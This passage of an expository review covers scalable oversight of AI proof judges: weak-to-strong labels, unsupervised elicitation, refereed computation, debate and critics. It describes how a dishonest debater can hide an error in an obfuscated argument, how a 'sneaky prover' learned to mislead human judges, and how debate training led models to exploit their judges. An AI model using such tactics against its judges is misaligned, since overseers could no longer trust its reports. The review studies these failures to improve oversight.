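The best of the datasets built from small models matched the standard one. But these models are weak only on average. On MATH, a set of harder problems, Qwen 3B scores 63.1 and Tülu started at 31.2, so Tülu's rise to 42.6 could have come from imitating a better solver. The first row is stronger evidence because both Qwen models in it are much worse than Tülu at GSM8K, yet Tülu still gained 3.8 points.

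In another test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer its own responses to those of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Its average score on eight benchmarks rose from 63.9 to 64.3. When they reversed the labels, the average fell to 63.2 instead. The changes are small but suggest that the gain depends on which response is labeled as better and isn't just a side effect of this kind of training.

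A clear difference in quality did not always help. Tülu got worse when it was trained to prefer responses from the largest Qwen model (72B) over those from the 32B or 14B model. During training, it became less likely to produce either kind of response. Geng and colleagues suspect this hurt because even the rejected responses were much better than Tülu's own.

### When the errors point the same way

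Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the result for a simple linear classifier, which sorts inputs into two classes. Each classifier is an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and so is the correct rule. A classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher.

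Training moves the student's arrow in the direction of the better teacher's arrow minus the worse teacher's. Because the better teacher is closer to the correct rule, this difference always has a part that points towards the rule, even if both teachers are worse than the student. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors. Training begins to help if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ × s

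where s measures how far those errors point in the same direction as the student's own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two randomly chosen directions are nearly perpendicular, so s is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues give the example of a student that is 80% accurate and teachers that are 70% and 60% accurate. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs of teachers would improve the student. Training for too long can still make the student pick up the teachers' errors.

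Real judges don't make errors in random directions. In the same example, the left-hand side is about 0.096. If the two teachers' errors are unrelated, the right-hand side is about 0.59 × ρ, where ρ is 0 if the teachers' part of the error is perpendicular to the student's and 1 if the two point the same way. Training therefore makes the student worse once ρ exceeds about 0.16. A model that already writes too smoothly errs in the same direction as a judge who rewards smoothness, and this calculation suggests that even a modest overlap could make training harmful.

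In the language-model experiments, each pair of responses was ranked by which model wrote each one. This ranking agreed with GPT-4o's preference 80.5% of the time. A non-expert who has to rank two proofs by reading them may not do as well, and their errors will correlate more with how the proofs look.

### Labels from a very small model

Tao and Li (2025), in *Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, used a tiny model, OPT-125M, as the judge. They started with about 100,000 pairs of chatbot responses that people had compared for helpfulness and harmlessness, trained OPT-125M on half of these comparisons, and had it label the other half. They then trained larger models on either its labels or the human labels for the same pairs, and scored the results with a separate reward model.

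Students trained with the tiny model's labels scored slightly higher than those trained with human labels. A student ten times the tiny model's size scored 4.84 instead of 4.63, and one about a hundred times its size scored 6.91 instead of 6.69. When GPT-4 compared responses from the two versions of a student, neither version was clearly ahead.

This is surprising because the tiny model agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs. When Tao and Li reversed human labels at random until agreement was also 60.6%, the smaller student scored only 3.91. So two sets of labels that disagree with the human labels equally often can have very different effects on a student's score.

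The tiny model mostly disagreed with people about close calls. Where they agreed, the scoring model rated the chosen response 2.27 points higher on average than the rejected one. Where they disagreed, it rated the tiny model's choice only 0.36 points lower on average than the human choice. Across all pairs, the tiny model's choices scored 1.23 points higher than the responses it rejected, compared with about 1.5 points for the human choices. If the tiny model had disagreed with people just as often but on random pairs, that gap would have been about 0.3 points.

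Some of the disagreements may also have been human mistakes. In 44.3% of them, the scoring model scored the tiny model's choice higher. Random human mistakes may have averaged out when the tiny model was trained on roughly 50,000 human comparisons. Even with the randomly reversed labels, the student ended 1.69 points above where it started. But the scoring model was also trained on preferences, so it may share some of the tiny model's biases.

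Expecting the same from proofs would be risky. When two chatbot responses look about equally good, they often are, so choosing the wrong one does little harm. But two proofs can be identical except for a sign error that makes one of them incorrect, so a judge who errs only on pairs that look close would still get some of the most important ones wrong.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

The best-known work on this problem dates from 2023, when Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what they called weak-to-strong generalisation. A small model stood in for the human supervisor. They trained it on half of a dataset with correct labels, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. Then they measured how much of the gap between the two models the larger one had recovered:

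(student trained on weak labels − supervisor) / (student trained on correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor is 60% accurate and the student would reach 80% with correct labels, a student that reaches 70% with the supervisor's labels has recovered half the gap. A student that recovers none of the gap is no better than its supervisor.

A large model may already have learned concepts such as truth from its initial training on text. If so, the weak labels only need to indicate which concept the developer wants, and the model can apply it more accurately than the supervisor did. This fails if the labels fit some other concept better. A non-expert's labels for proofs fit "a non-expert would find this convincing" better than "this is correct", and a capable model may have learned both concepts.

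Leike, who worked on the project, summarised the results in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. On a range of language tasks with correct answers, students did better than their supervisors, even when the student's initial training had used 10,000 times as much computation. On reward modelling, students hardly did better than their supervisors. Leike took this as some evidence that RLHF will not keep working as models overtake people, since the models would use only part of their ability. He warned that the comparison is only an analogy, because people differ from small models.

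The reward-model result is more relevant to preference-based training, but Tao and Li question how researchers measured it. The measured accuracy of a reward model depends on human choices, which are unreliable. When Tao and Li evaluated the text that trained models wrote, weak labels did as well as human ones. Both findings may be right, because a reward model can mispredict many individual votes and still improve the model it trains. Since 2023, researchers have also tried to avoid weak labels on the hard task by using reliable labels on easier tasks or no labels at all.

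### From easy problems to hard ones

People can reliably check proofs in a first course on number theory. A developer could train an AI judge on those proofs and then use it on research proofs, hoping that what it learned about correctness still applies. Zhiqing Sun and colleagues proposed this approach, called easy-to-hard generalisation, in 2024 as a way to train models beyond what people can supervise. They trained a reward model on easier mathematics problems and used it to evaluate solutions to harder ones.

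The method can fail even when the judge's labels are perfect. Suppose every incorrect proof in the easy set contains an algebra mistake. A judge that learns to check only the algebra will get all of them right. But it will also accept the polished argument from the first section, which has correct algebra but proves the converse.

Later tests have given mixed results. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When applied to the internal activity of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the probe ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. The figure was 67% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, although another method reached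 75% on that model when given a balanced mix of sequences.

Training on number comparisons transferred strikingly well in the larger model. But a developer facing a task that nobody can check couldn't tell whether they were getting 87% or 67%. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues remark in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that training on easy data doesn't work that well in practice if the hard data is different enough. Research mathematics could easily be different enough from coursework.

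### Labels that support each other

Unsupervised elicitation drops the judge's labels altogether. Its aim is to find out what a model already represents about a property such as correctness, and to train the model on that. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, do this by searching for a set of labels that support each other. (Wen also led the study in the previous section in which training made wrong answers more convincing.)

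The search gives each set of labels a score:

U = a × predictability − inconsistencies

To calculate predictability, the pretrained model looks at all the other labelled examples and estimates the probability of each label. The score adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. Inconsistencies are pairs of labels that cannot both be right, such as "A is better than B" together with "B is better than A". The constant a sets how much predictability counts. The search then works like this:

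1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight.
2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the rest.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If it is lower, keep it only occasionally, and less and less often as the search goes on.

If the labels follow a concept that the model represents well, such as mathematical correctness, the model can easily predict each label from the others. But giving every example the same label also makes the labels predictable, so the search penalises contradictions.

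A model trained on these labels judged whether GSM8K solutions were correct with 77.0% accuracy, compared with 78.1% for one trained on the true labels. On questions about common misconceptions, the figures were 90.9% and 92.0%. On comparisons of chatbot responses, the model trained on these labels was 68.0% accurate, compared with 65.5% for one trained on labels from individual annotators. Wen and colleagues also tested their method on a task that models do much better than people, deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote. The method was about 80% accurate, while people averaged 60%.

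Wen and colleagues then used the method to train a reward model on 5,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet. A stronger reward model scored the resulting assistant as highly, on average, as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality for those two subjects, which would mean that good human judgement still helped there.

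The method can find only concepts that are salient, or prominent, in the model. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a person who likes poems about the sun. They counted the poem containing the word "sun" as the better one in each pair, but their instructions said only to choose the better poem. The method's labels were no better than random guesses, because the link between quality and the sun was not salient in the model.

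With proofs, the bigger danger is that some other feature is more salient than correctness. Canavan and colleagues tested this on pairs of GSM8K solutions, one correct and one incorrect. When the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing its tense by less than 2. In another test, on whether political statements were true, nearly every method's labels matched the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts. These tests covered unsupervised methods and probes trained on easy data, and combining the two only partly solved the problem.

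Agreement among labels is therefore weak evidence that they are right. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that a model can improve itself by making its behaviour more coherent if its initial training has given it a good approximation of how the data arises. If a model has a mistaken idea of what makes a proof correct, labels that agree with each other may only make it apply that idea more consistently.

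### Moving from answers to proofs

GSM8K solutions are easier to label than proofs because two solutions that reach different answers can't both be right, a rule that Wen and colleagues' search uses. The rule doesn't apply to two proofs of the same theorem, since they reach the same conclusion. The search could still use the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other, but labels that always favor the more polished proof would satisfy it as well as labels that always favor the correct one.

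The method also has trouble with length. Anthropic says in its blog post that the method doesn't work with long inputs, because the model has to read many labelled examples at once. Wen and colleagues used 160 examples for the chatbot comparisons, and far fewer research proofs would fit in the same space. They used a modified version to handle longer inputs when training the Claude assistant, but did not test it on long proofs.

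Methods that look for a contrast between right and wrong proofs may still work on hard problems, where nearly all of a model's proofs are wrong and there might seem to be no contrast to find. Canavan and colleagues trained two kinds of unsupervised probe only on incorrect GSM8K solutions, and the probes did about as well as with a balanced set, or better. Training only on correct solutions made them clearly worse. The researchers found the first result surprising, and it comes from school mathematics and an 8-billion-parameter model.

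None of these experiments trained a model on non-experts' comparisons of complete proofs and then had experts grade what the model wrote. Most used a small model or a rule as the supervisor, or had no supervisor. Real non-experts, like the calculus novices in an earlier section, seem to make systematic errors that a model could learn, and the geometry of random directions would not remove those errors.

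Delta learning suggests a way to get ranked pairs of proofs without asking a non-expert to rank them. Geng and colleagues propose damaging existing outputs on purpose, and Leike describes doing the same to test supervision. A developer could take the clumsy proof about divisibility by 3, delete its 3k + 2 case and label the shortened version as worse. The label would probably be right even if the original proof contained some other mistake. Leike warns that it is hard to make the inserted flaws natural. A model trained on deleted cases might learn to include every case and still prove the converse of the statement it was given.

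## Giving the judge a critic, a debate or a smaller question

The judges described so far worked alone or with materials such as a reference solution or marking scheme. A critic, a model or person that points out possible errors, can help even when nobody has solved the problem. If the critic correctly locates an error, the judge can check that part instead of the whole proof.

### Finding the first disagreement

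This works best when the dispute is over a computer's record of its own calculation. Suppose a client with a slow computer pays several powerful servers to run a long computation, and some of the servers may lie. Ran Canetti, one of the theorists who defined S₂ᵖ, designed a way to settle such disputes with Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum, described in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (2011) and *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013). The client gets the right result as long as at least one server is honest.

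Suppose a computation starts with 3 and, at each step, squares the number and keeps the last two digits. Server A reports 21 as the result after eight steps, and server B reports 41. The client then requests earlier results from both servers.

1. After four steps, both say 21.
2. After six steps, A says 81 and B says 61.
3. After five steps, both say 41.

So they first disagree about step six, which squares 41. The client works out that 41² is 1,681, which ends in 81, and rejects B's result. That took three questions and one squaring instead of eight squarings. Each question halves the range of steps where the first disagreement could be, so a computation of a million steps needs about 20 questions. B can't avoid being caught by lying about the earlier results. The two records match at the start and differ at the end, so another lie only moves the first disagreement to a different step.

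In a real computation, the state after each step may take up gigabytes of memory, so the servers send a hash, a short fingerprint of the state that is practically impossible to fake. In the version in *Permissionless Refereed Tournaments* (2022), the referee's effort grows only with the logarithms of the number of steps and the memory's size.

The number of servers on each side does not matter. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, in *VerSum*, describe a system of this kind for computations over large public records, such as the 14 gigabytes of Bitcoin transactions that existed in early 2014. They point out that taking the majority answer is not enough. If 99 servers submit the same false record and one submits the true one, a vote would accept the false record, but a single dispute exposes all 99 servers.

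This works only if one party has done the work correctly. The parties must also agree on the starting point and the rules, every step must have exactly one right outcome, and the judge must be able to carry out a step. A Lean proof meets these conditions, but Lean's kernel can usually check the whole proof anyway. Prose proofs don't meet them, because readers can disagree about whether a step needs a reason and what the reason is. *Refereed Learning* (2025) extends this setting, in which one party is honest, to questions about AI models that the judge can only query from outside. It notes that the known protocols don't seem to apply directly to those questions.

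### Debating in ordinary language

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed something similar for arguments in ordinary language. Two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. The systems train by playing against each other, and one wins when the other loses. The paper's central claim is that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

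"AI safety via debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday. One system suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. Bali sounds better until the first system points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The traveller has to judge only this last point, rather than everything about the two places.

They also describe how much a debate could achieve in theory. A polynomial-time judge who reads one supporting document can solve the problems in NP. If a second debater may read that document and reply to it, the judge can solve every problem in a larger class, Σ₂ᵖ. This class contains S₂ᵖ, the class for a judge who only reads two documents. With a polynomial number of turns, the judge can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time.

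Counting primes shows how the extra turns help. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,499 primes below a million, which is one too many. Bob objects, so Alice has to say how many of them are below 500,000. If she gives the correct number, 41,538, she is committed to 36,961 in the upper half, which actually has 36,960. Bob says that the upper half is wrong, and Alice has to split that range as well. After about 20 splits, the dispute is over whether a single number is prime, and the judge has only had to do some addition and test that number.

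Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, because they assume that both debaters play perfectly, however much computation that takes. Whether lying is harder than refuting a lie is an empirical question. In their own experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from a few pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. But this judge lacked evidence that the debaters had, whereas someone judging a proof can see all of it but may not understand it.

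### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could win the argument about primes because he could count them himself and see which half was wrong. But in the experiments Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew must contain an error, although neither could say where. These are now called obfuscated arguments. The debates were about physics problems, and the judges had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong.

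Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. Let F be a false statement, and let A be a statement that neither debater can settle, for instance that some enormous number has an even number of prime factors. The dishonest debater makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Together these claims imply F, which is false, so one of them must be false. The second is false if A is true, and the first is false otherwise. The honest debater knows that F is false but can't tell which claim to attack without settling A. The dishonest debater then supports each claim with two more of the same kind, using new statements that nobody can settle. After 20 rounds there are about a million claims, and exactly one is false.

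In refereed computation, the referee could find the error with 20 questions, because comparing the honest record with the false one shows which half to search. Here, the honest debater has to guess which half 20 times in a row, with about a one-in-a-million chance of being right every time.

The honest debater can still say that there must be an error somewhere. But the dishonest debater can say the same about a long honest argument, and the judge will find it hard to tell the two situations apart because almost every claim in the dishonest argument is right too. Barnes and Christiano's honest arguments were also long. Two of them had about 30 claims each with less than half of the argument written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a single claim.

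They conclude that debate can be trusted mainly for arguments that are small enough for the debaters to search for errors, or robust enough to still hold despite a few errors. One reader suggested that both debaters write out their whole arguments first and then quote from each other's. The reply was that this works only when the arguments are short enough to write out.

Mathematicians normally write out their proofs, so obfuscation is less of a threat to a proof of a few pages, provided the critic can check every line. It becomes a threat again if the proof is too long for the critic to check, or if a non-expert needs every line broken down into simpler ones. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version of a proof that people can check may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when a version that another AI system can check is short.

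### Giving odds instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, outline a protocol in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. It works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, assuming that the ones before it are.
3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or right.
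4. That claim becomes the new main claim, and they repeat the process until the judge can decide a claim directly.

In each round, the judge also checks whether Bob's new probabilities fit the probability he gave before. Alice gains points for correctly predicting the direction of his error and loses points for getting it wrong, and later rounds count for more.

In the logical recipe, Bob can say that A has a 50% chance of being true and that, if it is, "if A is true, then F is true" has a 0% chance of being true. These answers fit his view that F is false, and he doesn't have to find the error to give them. Alice can't settle A either, so she can only guess whether his 50% is too high or too low. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) formalizes this and proves that Bob can find such probabilities without doing vastly more computation than Alice. If Alice lies, she can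 therefore expect almost no reward, but she can guarantee herself a reward by being honest.

The guarantee for an honest Alice depends on her arguments being stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's probabilities must not change the conclusion. Suppose she presents a correct proof with 1,000 steps, and Bob gives each step a 99.5% chance of being right. Multiplying these probabilities gives the whole proof a 0.7% chance of being right. Bob therefore rejects a correct proof because he was off by half a percentage point on each step, an error that a judge can hardly detect.

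Arguments from independent evidence are more stable. If any two of three independent pieces of evidence are enough for a conclusion, and each piece has a 90% chance of being right, the conclusion has a 97% chance. A proof that needs three steps, each with a 90% chance, has only a 73% chance. In the discussion of the proposal, Beth Barnes points out that its stability condition rules out any proof that needs all its steps to be right, which includes ordinary mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and Irving say the protocol still discourages lying when an argument is unstable, but can't guarantee that it will reward the truth.

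Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about how serious obfuscated arguments are, and Irving agreed. Barnes also said that the protocol does not solve the original examples. The open questions are how often true claims have stable arguments and whether a judge can tell that the supporting evidence is independent.

Other readers questioned the assumptions about the participants. A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the proof assumes they have the same knowledge and similar computing power, as two copies of one model would, and that a stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as rating pleasant-sounding claims as more probable. Alice could exploit such a bias because she writes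 the claims. Irving agreed that it can make the method unsafe even if debate adds no problems of its own.

### Hidden and visible evidence

Experiments on critics and debates have given mixed results, partly because the experiments differed in what the judge could see. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that criticisms written by a model helped people find flaws in summaries. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) notes that critics in this line of work sometimes invented problems, and that larger models were better critics but produced work that was harder to criticise.

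The clearest successes of debate come from experiments in which the judge could not read the full text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues had people debate questions about a story in front of human judges, who saw only the passages that the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under consultancy, in which a single person argues for one answer. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with AI models. Human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%, compared with 60% for human judges and 48% for AI judges who saw neither the story nor a debate.

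Part of this gain comes from debaters passing on evidence, since they can settle a question by quoting the right sentence. Consultancy was also a weak alternative, because the experimenters assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the tests to mathematics, coding and logic. These tasks, where the judge could see the whole problem, are closer to judging a proof. On them, debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy and mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

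### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues studied when a critic helps a judge who can already see everything. A strong model, the proposer, answered a programming or logic problem and argued for its answer. Another copy of the same model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and gave its reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. No model had to defend an answer it had not chosen, so consultancy is a fairer baseline here than in the earlier experiments.

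The researchers measured the judge's performance by macro-F1, the average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each score is high only if the judge gives that verdict to most of the answers that deserve it and seldom to others. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that calls every answer correct has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

The table shows the five pairs. Its last column gives the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own, listed first for consultancy and then for debate.

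| Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems | Solved by proposer / judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate | Judge checks for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% / 29% | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% / 13% | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% / 65% | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPT-OSS-20B | Code | 68% / 59% | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
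| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% / 52% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

Debate helped the first three pairs, where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It made no significant difference to the other two, where the critic and the judge were about equally good at this. The strong model was better at checking than at solving in all five pairs, so that alone was not enough for debate to help.

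Their judges also checked less for themselves once they could read the critique. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairs, we can't tell from the experiment which one mattered more. The three successful pairs were also the most capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal about the same experiments, summarises the result as a threshold in the judge's ability. Five pairs are too few to choose between these explanations.

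The tree-construction example shows what useful criticism looks like. In a rooted tree, each node has a subtree made up of itself and everything below it. The task is to build a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. The root's subtree contains all n nodes, and each of the other n − 1 subtrees contains at least one node, so the sum is at least 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected a request only if s was less than n.

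Without a critic, the judge checked the sample inputs and a trivial case, found nothing wrong, and accepted the program. The critic stated the true minimum and gave an input on which the program failed. The judge derived the minimum itself and traced the program with n = 3 and s = 3, where the smallest possible sum is 5. It then rejected the program. This only required adding up three subtree sizes and following the code for one input, not solving the problem.

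In a failure from the GPT-OSS pair, the critic made an equally good criticism, correctly noting that a program gave the wrong answer for n = 0. The judge wrote in a table of test cases that the program handled n = 0 separately. The program had no such code and would have printed 4, but the judge rejected the criticism with high confidence.

In the successful pairs, debate cut false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rejection of correct answers roughly unchanged. This would increase how often a judge picks the correct answer over an incorrect one by 4 to 5 points, based on the formula used earlier for undergraduates. That is a modest gain, although a judge comparing two criticised answers might do better than the formula predicts.

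A second round of arguments rarely changed the verdict. Judges who saw only the proposer's answer and the critic's first message agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, because the original prompt had urged the judge to be sceptical and had made it worse at consultancy.

In the three successful pairs, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. A separate judge is useful when the critic might be wrong or dishonest, but these critics gave their own opinions and weren't trained to win.

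The team also tried debates on mathematics problems with numerical answers. The debates went badly because models often reached the right number through steps that made no sense, even on olympiad problems published in the previous few months. A critic could show that a step was wrong without showing that the answer was wrong. The same criticism would count against a proof, where the steps matter. The researchers plan to try mathematics problems with marking schemes next, since each item in a scheme is a small claim that a judge can check.

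### Right verdict, wrong reason

Four of the six undergraduates who rejected the flawed real-analysis proof described earlier did so for a bad reason, and a judge with a critic can make the same mistake. To measure how often this happens, researchers need flawed solutions in which experts have marked the error. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected these in *FindTheFlaws* for medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, an invented language. They asked AI models whether each solution was flawed and, if so, what was wrong with it.

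On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but it was clearly worse at naming the error. The best model named the first error in 69% of the flawed science solutions and 87% of the flawed mathematics solutions. When o3 was also given the correct solution, it matched the experts on 79% and 91%. So with a correct solution for comparison, o3 found some errors that the best model missed without one.

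The hardest items were arguments that correctly judged whether a program worked but gave the wrong reason. The best model explained the flaw in 40% of them, while the human experts used as a baseline did so in only 26%. The experts' score may be low partly because experts describe the same fault differently, and another AI model decided whether two descriptions matched. But the low score suggests that people and models are less likely to notice a critic's bad reasons when they agree with its conclusion.

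These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the collection tests models working alone. In two studies reported in *Confirmation Bias* (2025), Recchia and other colleagues tested people with AI help. Participants judged answers from an AI system that they knew was usually but not always right. None of the simple aids improved accuracy overall, though in one study, showing arguments for both possible answers helped when the system was wrong. In the other, people became more confident in the system's answers, including wrong ones, after researching them online.

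Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging data and concluded that people had probably done well partly because they knew things the models did not. This advantage shrinks as models improve, and a non-expert judging a proof has little of it to begin with.

### Training proofs for a weaker reader

Developers can also train the author to write proofs that a weaker reader can check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI called this property legibility, and in 2024 they tested a way to train for it on school mathematics problems. Their method built on the prover-verifier games that Cem Anil and colleagues had proposed in 2021. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A large model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier accepted, which had to be correct when it played the "helpful prover" and incorrect when it played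 the "sneaky prover". The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

The sneaky prover keeps producing mistakes that the verifier currently misses, so the verifier can learn to catch them. The verifier became harder to fool during training. People with little time also became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged solutions during training. They became less accurate at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so training also produced a model that was good at misleading people.

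The helpful prover, trained to write legible solutions, solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. The method also needs known answers during training to decide which solutions count as helpful and which as sneaky. A developer could train on school problems and hope that the model still writes checkable solutions to research problems, but this relies on easy-to-hard generalisation, with the uncertainties described in the previous section.

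Later projects have kept parts of this design. DeepSeekMath-V2 also kept retraining its judge on the prover's latest proofs. Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported in 2024 that training models to win debates made judges more accurate, again on questions about a text the judge could not see. The title of a July 2026 research update, *RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift alongside Judge Hacking*, reports both an improvement and the familiar problem of models learning to exploit the judge.

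### Which objections a non-expert can test

These aids leave the judge very different amounts of work. Refereed computation leaves one step to check, and a good criticism leaves one calculation to check or one input to try. A debate can do the same if the honest side can find the error. The judge still has to read a more legible proof from beginning to end, although each line is easier to follow. A second advocate for the answer gives the judge more to read and nothing new to check. Elasky and colleagues found that adding one did not help as much as adding a critic.

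How much a critic helps the judge of a proof depends largely on the kind of error. A critic of the polished argument about divisibility by 3 could tell the judge to replace 3 with 8 and try n = 4. A critic of the false claim about primes of the form 4k + 1 could point out that it fails for 9. A judge who could not have found either example can check both in under a minute. If the critic says a proof leaves out a case, the judge can look for that case.

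Other objections take more knowledge to assess. Someone might fairly object that the student who went from n·n = 3x to "3 divides n" left out the main idea, but the judge can't tell whether the omission makes the proof unacceptable without knowing what a reader of such a proof may take for granted. If a proof confuses two ways in which a sequence of functions can approach a limit, as some in *QEDBench* did, the judge has to learn the difference before assessing the objection.

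Even when objections are easy to test, they can only show that a proof is wrong. If the critic finds no error, the judge still has to decide how likely the proof is to be correct. Suppose a critic finds a checkable error in 80% of flawed proofs and never persuades the judge to reject a correct one. On hard problems, where 90% of proofs might be flawed, about 64% of the proofs the judge doesn't reject would still be flawed.

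Comparing two proofs hides this problem. When exactly one proof is correct, a judge with this critic picks it 90% of the time, and has to guess only when the critic misses the error. If the judge also believes false objections to 20% of the correct proofs, the figure drops to 80%. When both proofs are flawed, the judge still has to choose, and will tend to choose the one whose error the critic missed.
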